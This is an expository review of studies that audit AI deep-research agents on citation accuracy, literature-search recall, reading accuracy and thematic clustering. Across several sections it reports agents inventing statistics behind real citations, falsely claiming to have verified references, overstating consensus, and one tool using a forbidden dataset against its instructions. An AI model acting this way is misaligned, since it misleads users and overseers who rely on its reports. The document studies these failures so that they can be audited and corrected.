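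Deep research didn't consistently give more balanced answers than ordinary search. The share of one-sided answers fell from 83% to 63% for Perplexity but rose from 52% to 63% for You.com. Among Microsoft's products, it rose from 49% for Bing to 95% for Copilot Think Deeper. The tone also became more cautious, which can make a one-sided answer harder to notice. Perplexity's share of overconfident answers, for example, fell from 82% to 6%.

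Checking citations can't detect a one-sided answer, because every statement in it may be true and correctly cited. An auditor can ask the question again with the opposite wording and compare the sources. When Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 why we should ban bottled water, and then why we should not, each answer largely supported the position in the question.

### Working links, relevant pages and wrong facts

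*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC, 2026) tested 14 models in May 2026. It assessed separately whether each link works, whether the page is on the topic of the sentence, and whether the page supports the facts in the sentence. A program checked the links, and a language model judged the other two.

For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77% of facts passed the check. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on facts (76.8%) and GPT-5 Mini did worst (38.9%). Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

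The paper describes 130 research questions, but each model probably answered only 30. All 14 success rates (the share of questions for which a model produced a report with valid citations) are multiples of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, and five of these rates are impossible with 130 questions. With 30 questions, Pixtral Large, an open model with a success rate of 16.7%, would have produced only five usable reports.

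### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and page visits) for two models. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
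| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The paper's headline figure is an average drop of about 42%, measured in percentage points. The two models' declines were very different, at 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

The team attributes the decline to information overload. A model given hundreds of passages may confuse two similar studies or attach one study's number to another. This is plausible, but the scoring method could produce some of the decline even if the models read their sources equally well at every depth.

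The judge checks each citation separately, so a sentence that combines facts from three studies and correctly cites all three can fail on every citation, because no single study contains everything in the sentence. An agent that has read more will probably write more sentences like this. The program that extracts citations also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. In a longer report with one citation per paragraph, the judge would therefore test many sentences against a source that the agent cited only for the last one.

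The starting scores may also rest on very few citations. The paper gives no sample sizes or error bars for this test, but 78.6% and 80.0% match 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5, and an agent with two tool calls can't cite many pages. If those were the counts, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would run from about 52% to 92%, so its later decline would still be real. Claude's would run from 38% to 96%, which includes all its later scores.

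The main test gives another reason for caution, because the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls and GPT-5.4 still scored 47.7%, higher than it scored in the depth test at any setting of 10 or more calls. If those are calls per report, the choice of questions or instructions must affect scores a great deal.

The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.4's citations passed this check less often when it could search more, but it does not show why. A better design would collect the sources once, have the model write about the same list of points using 5, 20 or 100 of those sources, and judge each sentence against all its citations together.

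### Where errors enter the research run

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three open-source systems in August 2026. In each, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The method compares what each component wrote with what it received. A sentence that goes beyond the input counts as a hallucination. Otherwise, the component may have relied on uncited input, left out the citation, or cited only some of the sources it needed.

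Components that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets copied from single pages were faulty, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries of a whole set of search results and 70.8% of those in the researcher's notes. Copying is easier than summarising, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because another system, MS-Agent, had a mistake rate of 0.9% in its written summaries of single documents.

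The orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports. About 30% of its errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The tracing method probably overstates the orchestrator's share, because it starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error.

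TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, failed differently. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its final reports, and it repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented. Auditors should be especially suspicious of exact numbers in reports from small models.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q. Giving the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling it not to use uncited information raised the share to 69.6%. The standard errors are three to four points, so neither gain is certain.

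*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan et al., 2026) traced errors through the runs of six agents, five of them commercial. Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in anything the agent had visibly retrieved, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong source. The 100 questions were chosen to provoke errors, so rates in ordinary use should be lower. The team reconstructed the commercial agents' runs from what the websites displayed, so some claims counted as unsupported may come from pages the websites did not show.

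For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first third of the run. But under 2% of any agent's planned steps were based on an earlier hallucination, so most unsupported claims didn't lead to other errors in this way. An auditor with limited time should probably begin with the final writing step.

Agents also used less of what they found later, even when it was more relevant. Among equally relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. This is a serious problem for safety reviews, because the only study to report a rare harm would form a small group.

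*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, December 2025) classified failures in about 1,000 reports. It introduced a set of test tasks, FINDER, and a list of 14 failure types, DEFT. The most common type was invented content that looks professional (18.95% of failures), followed by gathering too little information (16.30%). Failure to verify information accounted for 8.72%. These are shares of all failures, so they don't show how many reports contained invented content. DEFT also has no separate category for unsupported citations.

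The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes two of the cases. One system gave an investment fund's annual return over 20 years as exactly 30.2%, a figure that isn't public. Another listed 24 references and claimed to have verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research.

### How far model graders agree with people

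Nearly all these scores depend on a language model judge. Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 100 pairs of statements and sources and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate. They name GPT-5 as the judge in the main text but GPT-4 in an appendix. Any bias a GPT-5 judge has towards GPT-5's answers can't explain much of the pattern, since GPT-5 had both the highest and the lowest citation accuracy.

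Hirsch and colleagues compared their method's labels with human labels on 50 sentences. The labels matched 76% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two people labelling the same sentences reached a kappa of only 0.71, so part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their fact checker after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, but reported no agreement figure.

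Agreement was better in other tests. Kappa was 0.79 to 0.88 in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which classifies citation failures in models with search, and 0.82 in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal reports. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of medical claims, the judge's kappa was 0.86 with one person and 0.81 with another. That judge's task was easier because it compared each claim with a short quotation instead of a whole web page.

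Model judges don't all err in the same direction. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers and a model agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported, and that the model was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. In the medical test, the judge was stricter in every disagreement with either person. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly.

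Goo and colleagues ran five judges on the same answers in July 2026, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Three of the judges mostly agreed on which citations were fine, but 60 to 80% of the citations that one flagged were accepted by another. A system could therefore look several times worse than a competitor only because a stricter judge graded it.

They attribute much of the difference to false alarms, since the strictest judge had accepted only 25% of the supported claims in an earlier test with human labels. But if it had been that strict with the new answers, it would have flagged most of them, and it flagged only 18%. A judge's error rate on one set of claims evidently doesn't carry over to another. The team also set a threshold to catch 90% of unsupported citations in an easy set, and that threshold caught only 37% in a harder one.

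Human labels can be wrong too. *DeepFact* (2026), a set of claims from research reports, includes a reason with each label so that others can challenge and correct the label.

### Paywalls and partial support

| Work | If the source won't open | If the source supports only part of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Venkit and colleagues | Leave it out (about 15% of links) | The judge can answer "partial", but the grid has only yes or no |
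| Onweller and colleagues | Fail the link check | Fail the fact check if a fact is absent or uncertain |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Use the copy the agent retrieved | Count it as a hallucination |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Not applicable, since the judge sees a quotation | Give it a separate grade |

These rules can change a score considerably. In the e-cigarette example, suppose the systematic review (source A) is behind a paywall and the judge leaves it out. That removes both correct citations, and citation accuracy falls from 2/5 to 0/3. If A is available but the judge counts the news article's partial support for statement 3 as support, accuracy rises to 3/5.

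Excluding paywalled sources also biases the sample, because medical trials are more likely than news articles to be paywalled. Saving the text the agent read is a better solution, since it also protects the audit against later changes to the page.

Goo and colleagues warn that showing a judge only the beginning of a passage makes citations look unsupported several times more often. Onweller and colleagues gave their relevance judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page, so they may have underestimated relevance.

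Scores from separate papers shouldn't be put in one ranking, because the papers use different rules, judges and questions. For example, DeepTRACE reported a citation accuracy of 58% for Perplexity's deep research in August 2025, while the OPPO team reported 5% in December 2025.

### Models from the second half of 2026

The tests above cover older models. The nearest equivalent for current ones is *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), a November 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna and of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Models are asked whether a research question has already been studied, and the test checks whether the papers they cite cover as much of the question as the models claim. It doesn't measure citation accuracy for whole reports.

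The 40 questions came from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training, and the search excluded those papers. In 43 cases, the models' answers described a cited paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one core part, such as the method or the outcome. In 34 of these cases (79%), the paper was much further from the question. An agent could make the same kind of mistake about a risk, for example by citing a study of experts as evidence about novices.

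When Zyskind asked the models to check the papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger test with constructed questions, three of the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and accepted 230 of 245 correct ones, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. The models could usually recognize when a paper didn't support a claim, so better reading ability alone may not fix the problem.

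GPT-6 Astra was also the independent grader, and AI models did all the other labelling, so shared mistakes could affect these figures. The result hardly changes without Astra's own answers, since the other models rejected 25 of their 28 wrong claims.

The models' ordinary answers also understated gaps in the literature that the models could identify when asked for a yes or no. In that format, Astra correctly judged 98% of the 40 questions to be unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately, but their ordinary answers differed more from their judgements. A regulator who asks whether anyone has tested a particular hazard could therefore be told that related work largely covers it, even though the model would answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

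Zyskind corrected this by building the answer from the model's yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the cited papers, which raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Telling models to state their judgement first helped much less, because they went on to describe the related papers in a way that made the question sound partly answered. A user can run similar checks by hand by opening a new session for each decisive claim, pasting in the full text of the cited source, and asking which parts of the claim the source does not support.

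## A 102-article test of finding, reading and summarising a literature

Checking a synthesis's citations cannot reveal relevant studies that it left out. Counting these omissions requires a list of every study the tool should have found.

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues had such a list for *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). It came from a 2025 review, led by the Manchester meteorologist David Schultz, of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. In the original definition, the plume is a layer of warm, dry air above a moist one. Schultz and his colleagues searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for the exact phrase, and found 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Of these, 84 mention the plume in passing. The other 18, the "substantial" articles, rely on it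 for their argument or are specifically about it.

The list is complete only for that phrase in those sources, so it excludes articles that describe the same weather under another name. But if a tool searches for the phrase and misses an article, the team can identify the article, its publication date and its publisher.

### Finding the articles

Five tools received the same prompt in July and August 2026. Three were online assistants in their deep research modes. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's own computer and can use its browser.

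| Tool | Model | Articles found, of 102 | After library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |
| All five together | | 57 | |

Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody can check the other 19. Every article the tools named was on the list of 102. An auditor who looked up the seven articles from Claude's web interface would have found that all were real and relevant, but would have seen nothing to suggest that 95 others were missing.

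Most of the missing articles only mention the plume, so a reviewer might not need them. It is more worrying that each tool found only 4 to 12 of the 18 substantial articles. Together, the tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

The team discarded a sixth search, by Google's NotebookLM, because the tool had used the review's public dataset despite an instruction not to. That search also returned an article that doesn't exist, with the DOI of an unrelated paper.

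All the tools ran on entry-level paid plans, which limit how much a deep research run can search. The team also didn't control logins and browser settings uniformly across the five searches, so the table is a poor guide to which model searches best.

### What a library login changed

The team controlled access more carefully in a second test. Codex and Claude Code each ran twice with an identical prompt, once with browser cookies cleared and once after the first author had signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. With the subscriptions, Codex's total rose from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. Journals hosted by the publisher Wiley supplied 32 of Codex's 40 extra articles and 41 of Claude Code's 64.

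Besides paywalls, blocked requests and scanned pages made articles harder to find. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so the agent found none of the 11 on the list. Codex could access the site and found 8. Google Scholar interrupted both agents with a bot check. Wiley offers older articles from the magazine *Weather* only as scanned images, so a search can't match the phrase in them. The five tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from before 2005, compared with 7 of the 11 articles of that age in other journals.

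Web of Science requires a subscription and searches only titles, abstracts and keywords. It returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. Logging in gave the agents subscription access and also got them past some of the blocks, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

Under PRISMA-S, reviewers should report the database, platform, search string, limits and date. Codex's two runs could have had identical entries for all of these, yet one found almost twice as many articles as the other. Reviewers who use an agent should therefore also record whose subscriptions it used, whether its browser carried cookies, which sites blocked it, and whether each search covered full texts. They also need to include a complete list of the articles it found, which Gemini didn't supply. An auditor without a university login will then know why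 her results differ, even if she can't repeat the search.

Developers sometimes leave out access failures when they count omissions. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an automated meta-analysis system and compares the system's output with a human meta-analysis of seven studies. The system included five. It never found the sixth, and it couldn't process the seventh because the PDF wasn't readily available for automatic download. The paper gives a "corrected" recall of six out of seven, apparently by counting the study that the system couldn't process. That may be a fair measure of the search method, but the pooled result still left out the study.

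### How many studies other search tools find

Commercial research tools also miss studies they could have reached. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, gave the questions from four existing reviews to Elicit Pro, which picks the 500 most relevant papers from its index and then screens them. Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible studies on average, and the original searches found 94.5%. Most of the studies counted as eligible came from the original reviews, so the original searches were bound to score well. Golder had also worked on two of those reviews.

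The original reviews included 195 publications, and Elicit's final lists left out 125. Of these, 91 weren't among the 500 papers that reached screening, and Elicit rejected the other 34 at that stage. One rejected study met every criterion but scored 4.8, and inclusion required a score above 4.8. Of the 91 that never reached screening, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searches, and 51 of those were free to read. Elicit's main problem was therefore ranking rather than access, which was the main problem for the coding agents.

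Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original reviews had missed, including four randomised trials that neither MEDLINE nor Embase had indexed. Its lists were shorter, and their precision averaged 41.8%, compared with 7.55% for the human searches. Lau and Golder sensibly recommend it as a supplement.

*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, reports a much larger test, in which average search recall was 95.0% across 888 Cochrane reviews before any screening. Four of the eight authors work for Elicit and the others for Pfizer. In the earlier test, also before screening, Elicit found 104 of the 195 publications (53%).

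Elicit may well have improved between March 2025 and November 2026. But Tang and colleagues counted only studies with a working DOI, which probably removes many older and obscure ones. They also don't state in their abstract how many papers each search returned. Elicit can now gather up to 40,000 papers for a review, and it is much easier to include 95% of the relevant studies in a list of thousands than in a list of 500.

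Results for other tools vary just as widely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarises 18 studies of 22 search tools, with a median recall of 17% and a range from 0% to 97%. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited. Three newer agents reached 25% at most, mainly by listing more papers. But experts cite papers for many reasons, so not every missing paper is a serious omission.

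Less evidence is available on Undermind, which searches repeatedly and refines its results. Nekolaichuk (2026), in *The Elephant in the Room*, set out to compare it with 50 systematic reviews in exercise science and to search each question twice, but according to the conference abstract, the analysis is still under way.

### Whether the same question returns the same studies twice

Each tool in the Spanish plume study ran once per task, so the study can't show how much the results would vary by chance. Other tests suggest the variation is large, at least for open-ended questions.

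Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times in April 2026. They compared the reports in pairs with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items in both together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. For cited web addresses, the median was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports would share about two. The names of organisations, products and hacking groups overlapped more, with a median of 0.12, or about 35 shared names out of 162 in each report. The agent was therefore more consistent about its subjects than about its sources. Matching exact addresses is a strict test, because two pages may support the same claim and one document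 may have several addresses.

Counting whole websites instead of pages gives higher overlap. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports typical overlaps of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity when someone repeats a query. At 0.50, two lists of equal length share two thirds of their websites.

Some of the variation comes from the search results, before the model reads anything. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a test that sent the same 100 queries to Google twice within a short time. On average, 7.67 of the top ten results appeared both times, and the overlap was lower after a week.

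Different users see different articles too. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, librarians gave identical prompts to six chat tools in 2024. Each librarian's chance of seeing a given real article ranged from 21% with ChatGPT to 87% with OpenEvidence. With four to seven librarians testing each tool, ChatGPT's 21% means that its users saw almost no articles in common. Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold (2026), in *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision*, also found low reproducibility in the literature review tools they tested and judged them unsuitable for systematic reviews.

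This probably doesn't weaken the login test much, because the number of known papers that an agent finds may vary less than the sources of an open-ended report. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven agents each searched five times for 19 known papers on a heart-muscle protein. The best agent found about half of them, and the next best, GPT-5.5, found 38.9% on average, give or take 2.6 percentage points. If the Spanish plume searches varied as little, chance couldn't explain why Codex's total nearly doubled after the login or why Claude Code's rose fivefold. Most of the new articles also came from a publisher whose journals the login opened, so better access is the most likely explanation.

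*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that combining several runs roughly doubled the number of papers, and it suggests treating those that recur as a "high confidence set". That makes sense for finding the central papers on a topic, but it could be misleading for a rare harm, because the one study that reports it may turn up in a single run. Combining tools also doesn't help when they all face the same barrier. In the Spanish plume study, the four other tools together added only 15 articles to Codex's 42.

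Elicit concedes that its semantic search, which ranks papers by meaning, is "less transparent and reproducible" than a keyword search. It now offers both kinds of search and logs them. It describes the keyword searches as "100% reproducible", although Hamilton and colleagues found that when human searches were rerun, the number of results differed from the original by more than 10% in about half of cases.

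### Reading: a mention is not a discussion

In the second task, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM received PDFs of all 102 articles, so access no longer mattered. Each had to fill in a table with one row per article and 17 columns, including how central the plume was to the article, how the article used the term, and a supporting quotation with its page number.

Codex, NotebookLM and Claude all recognized the 18 substantial articles. But they also misclassified many of the 84 passing mentions as substantial: 66 (79%) for Codex, 65 (77%) for NotebookLM and 34 (40%) for Claude.

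| | Review says substantial | Review says passing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude says substantial | 18 | 34 | 52 |
| Claude says passing | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 18 | 84 | 102 |

Claude agreed with the review on 68 of the 102 articles, or 67%, but a tool that called every article a passing mention would have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

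κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here *A* is the observed agreement, 0.667, and *E* is the agreement expected if both raters had kept their totals but assigned the labels at random. The chance of both choosing "substantial" is 18/102 × 52/102 = 0.09, and the chance of both choosing "passing" is 84/102 × 50/102 = 0.40. That makes *E* about 0.49 and kappa 0.34, usually described as fair agreement. The tool that labelled every article "passing" would score 0. Codex and NotebookLM scored 0.09, little better than chance. Codex labelled 84 articles as substantial and 18 as passing, which happens to be the reverse of the review's totals.

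Kappa weights both kinds of mistake equally, but here their consequences differed. Claude missed no substantial article, so a reviewer could have read the 52 it selected and skipped the other 50. With Codex, she would have had to read 84. Al Kalbani and colleagues counted every departure from the original review as an error and did not report how well two people would agree on the same articles, so it is unclear how high a careful human would score.

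The mistake becomes more serious when someone counts the articles. If a tool reported that 84 papers discuss a side effect, but 66 of them mentioned it only in the introduction, a regulator could think the side effect had been studied far more thoroughly than it had.

The tools made similar mistakes with more specific questions. According to the review, seven of the articles describe a weather feature called a prefrontal trough. NotebookLM found six of those but also reported the feature in 33 others. Codex made no false reports but found only one of the seven.

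### Accurate quotations and wrong readings

A script then searched for every quotation from the three tables, first on the page the tool had named and then in the rest of the article. It ignored differences in spacing, hyphenation and line numbering.

| | Codex | Claude | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Word for word in the cited article | 100 | 101 | 94 |
| Word for word and on the page named | 100 | 98 | 42 |

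NotebookLM dropped or changed words in the other seven quotations without marking the changes. Its page numbers were unreliable, partly because it mixed PDF page numbers with those printed in the journals.

Codex did best in this check, with every quotation exact and on the right page, but it misclassified more passing mentions than any other tool. A correct quotation shows that the tool copied from the right article, but not that it interpreted correctly how the article uses the sentence. Large-scale tests of citation support, like those of deep research agents, might also miss this error, because an article that mentions the plume once does support the statement that it mentions the plume.

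### Summaries and false consensus

For the third task, the same three tools each wrote a critical synthesis of the 102 articles on ten set themes, with a source and page for every claim. Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A was Schultz, who had led the original review. Reviewer B, Alexandra Anderson-Frey, studies severe storms and hadn't worked on that review. They rated each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the table gives their average scores for two of the criteria and overall.

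| | Accuracy (A, B) | Insight (A, B) | All five criteria (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2, 3.7 | 3.4, 2.3 | 3.68, 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7, 3.8 | 3.2, 2.4 | 3.34, 2.92 |
| Claude | 4.3, 3.6 | 4.2, 2.5 | 4.32, 2.82 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. The conclusion about insight fits Reviewer B's scores better than those of Reviewer A, who gave Claude a score of 4.2 for insight. The two reviewers gave the same score only 24% of the time and came within one point 67% of the time. If they had picked scores at random, the figures would have been 20% and 52%. They also ranked the tools differently. Schultz may have favoured a synthesis that resembled his own review, especially as four of the ten themes came from concerns raised in that review.

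The accuracy scores are also overall impressions, because nobody counted the false claims. The low scores for insight may partly reflect the prompt, which had many rules against unsupported statements but nothing that encouraged interpretation.

Both reviewers noticed that all three tools overstated the agreement in the eighth theme, which asked where the literature agrees. The prompt had told the tools not to describe anything as a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus" on one point and called the plume "the primary driver of Europe's most severe summertime convective hazards".

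The question may have encouraged this, since a request for areas of agreement suggests that there are some. Misreading passing mentions could also contribute. If thirty articles repeat a claim from one earlier paper, they add no new evidence, but a tool that treats each mention as a discussion may count thirty studies in agreement. *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (aarontay, 2025) describes Consensus, a commercial search tool that offers to assess how far the research on a topic agrees. To do that well, it would have to separate the studies that tested a claim from those that repeated it. An auditor can do the same for a single claim of consensus by opening the cited articles and counting how many present their own evidence.

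The syntheses also left out articles that were available to the tools. Codex identified all 18 substantial articles in the reading task but cited only 13 of them in its synthesis. Four of the five it left out were from 2020 or later. Claude cited all 18, along with 61 articles that mention the plume only in passing.

The last theme was gaps in the research. NotebookLM only repeated gaps stated in the articles. Codex and Claude inferred others from what the articles lacked, and came close to the original review's recommendations. However, the review had been public for over a year, so it could have been in the models' training data.

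### Errors that a citation check would miss

One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, which contradicts the original definition. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so a checker who opened the cited source could find the sentence fully supported. Only someone who knew the definition or compared the articles would notice the error. A drug review could repeat a wrong dose in the same way if enough papers had copied it.

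Al Kalbani and colleagues list other errors that they think no citation audit would catch. One synthesis used the abbreviation for "convective inhibition" to mean "capping inversion", a related but different term. Another described a warm conveyor belt, which is a stream of warm air, as bringing cooler air. Two renamed an established process or invented a term for it. A check that only confirms that sources and quotations exist would miss all of these, but a reader who compared the conveyor belt sentence with its source would probably spot the mistake.

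NotebookLM's synthesis contained two direct quotations, both with errors that a simple check would catch. One was real but had the wrong page number. The other was not in the cited article, and Schultz traced it to a referee's comment on its manuscript. NotebookLM was supposed to use only the uploaded PDFs, so the quotation may have come from the model's training data.

### Why the tables were easier to audit

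The script could check all 302 quotations in the three tables because each had its own cell, next to the article and page it came from. Schultz had to find each quotation in the syntheses and look it up by hand. He checked all of NotebookLM's quotations, but only those in the first two of Claude's ten themes. Codex's synthesis contained no quotations.

A table with one row for each of the 102 articles also makes omissions visible, because a missing article leaves a missing row, whereas nothing in Codex's prose shows that five substantial articles are absent. The team could measure how often the tools misread passing mentions only because every article had a recorded classification to compare with the review's. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore suggest asking a tool for a table as well as a synthesis.

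A person still needs to check most of the table's cells. The original review recorded matching information for only 4 of the 17 columns, so the team couldn't score the tools' entries on matters such as where the air came from or what hazards it caused. An auditor could instead compare 30 randomly chosen rows with the articles themselves. If she found no errors, she could be about 95% confident that no more than eight of the 102 rows were wrong.

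## When AI groups a literature: an experiment on 100 published maps

Few decision makers will read a table with 102 rows, so whoever writes the synthesis usually sorts the articles into themes. These themes are a map of the literature, even if they appear only as section headings.

A map contains claims that no single citation can support. Putting two studies under one theme implies that they have something important in common. Readers also draw conclusions from the size of each theme, so one with 200 papers looks well studied and one with three looks neglected. *Mapping Value Co-creation Literature in the Technology and Innovation Management Field*, a review of business research, lists finding underexplored lines of research as one reason to map a field. Some readers also assume that the papers in a theme agree, which is riskier because the papers may share only a subject.

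Unsupported clustering means dividing a literature into themes that the studies, or the links between them, don't justify. It is hard to notice because every paper can be real, relevant and accurately summarised. Suppose a synthesis splits five studies of whether AI helps novices make toxins among three themes called "education", "chemistry" and "model evaluation". A reader would see one or two studies under each theme and could conclude that hardly anyone had studied the question.

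### Grouping papers by their references

One way to group papers without relying on anybody's reading of them is to use their reference lists. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier work. If *R*ᵢ is the set of works that paper *i* cites, the strength of its link with paper *j* is the number of works they share:

*w*ᵢⱼ = |*R*ᵢ ∩ *R*ⱼ|

For example, if one paper cites works 1 to 4 and another cites works 3 to 6, the strength of their link is 2 because they share works 3 and 4. Direct citation, a simpler method, links two papers if one cites the other. An algorithm then looks for groups of papers with many links within each group and few between groups.

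An auditor with the same reference lists, software and settings can rebuild these groups, at least approximately. But the groups don't show what the papers conclude. Two papers that draw opposite conclusions from the same ten trials have reference lists that overlap heavily, so coupling will tend to group them together.

### The experiment

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, tested how well language models describe the themes of a literature. They started with 100 published reviews that had mapped a field by bibliographic coupling, mostly in business, technology and sustainability. From each review, they took the search query and the published descriptions of its themes. They reran the searches in Scopus, a large database of abstracts and citations, and regrouped the papers with the standard Louvain algorithm, adjusted to produce the same number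 of groups as the original review. A typical field had about 490 papers and five groups.

Language models then described each theme under six setups, which the paper calls pipelines. At one extreme, the model got only the search query and the number of themes. At the other, it got the ten most strongly linked papers from each ready-made group and only had to describe the group.

### The adjusted Rand index

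To compare two groupings of the same papers, one can take every pair of papers and ask whether each grouping puts them together. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts the pairs that both groupings put together and corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

ARI = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*S* is the number of pairs that both groupings put together. *M* is the average number of pairs a grouping puts together. *E* is the number of matches expected by chance, which is the product of the two groupings' pair counts divided by the number of possible pairs. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

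Suppose there are six papers on e-cigarettes. Papers A, B and C are trials that cite the same earlier trials, and D, E and F are surveys that cite the same earlier surveys, so citation links give the groups ABC and DEF. A model reads the abstracts and groups the papers by age instead, with A, B and D about teenagers and C, E and F about adults. Each grouping puts 6 of the 15 possible pairs together, but only AB and EF are together in both. So *S* is 2, *M* is 6 and *E* is 6 × 6 / 15 = 2.4:

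ARI = (2 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4) ≈ −0.11

There are ten ways to split six papers into two groups of three. One matches the citation groups exactly and scores 1, and the other nine each score −0.11, so the average is 0, as it should be.

The model's two themes would read well, and a regulator deciding about sales to teenagers would get more use from them than from a division into trials and surveys. A low ARI shows that two groupings differ, but not which is better.

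### Similar wording, different groups

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez first compared the models' descriptions with those of the human authors, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Every pipeline scored above 0.8, even the one given no papers.

For the ARI, software placed each paper with the description that was closest to its title and abstract, and compared the resulting groups with the citation-based ones. These are the median scores:

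| Pipeline | What the model received | ARI, coupling | ARI, direct citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | The search query | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Corpus | Titles and abstracts of all papers | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Corpus-select | The same, but it first chose papers for each theme | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Labeled | All papers, already grouped | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Labeled-select | The same, but it first chose papers from each group | 0.15 | 0.30 |
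| Ranked | The ten most strongly linked papers in each group | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Human authors | Their own review | 0.05 | Not tested |

The citation column probably covers only 20 of the reviews, since every pipeline's share of wins there is a multiple of 5%. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and tried a second measure of text similarity on a subset of 20 reviews, and ready-made groups helped in every case.

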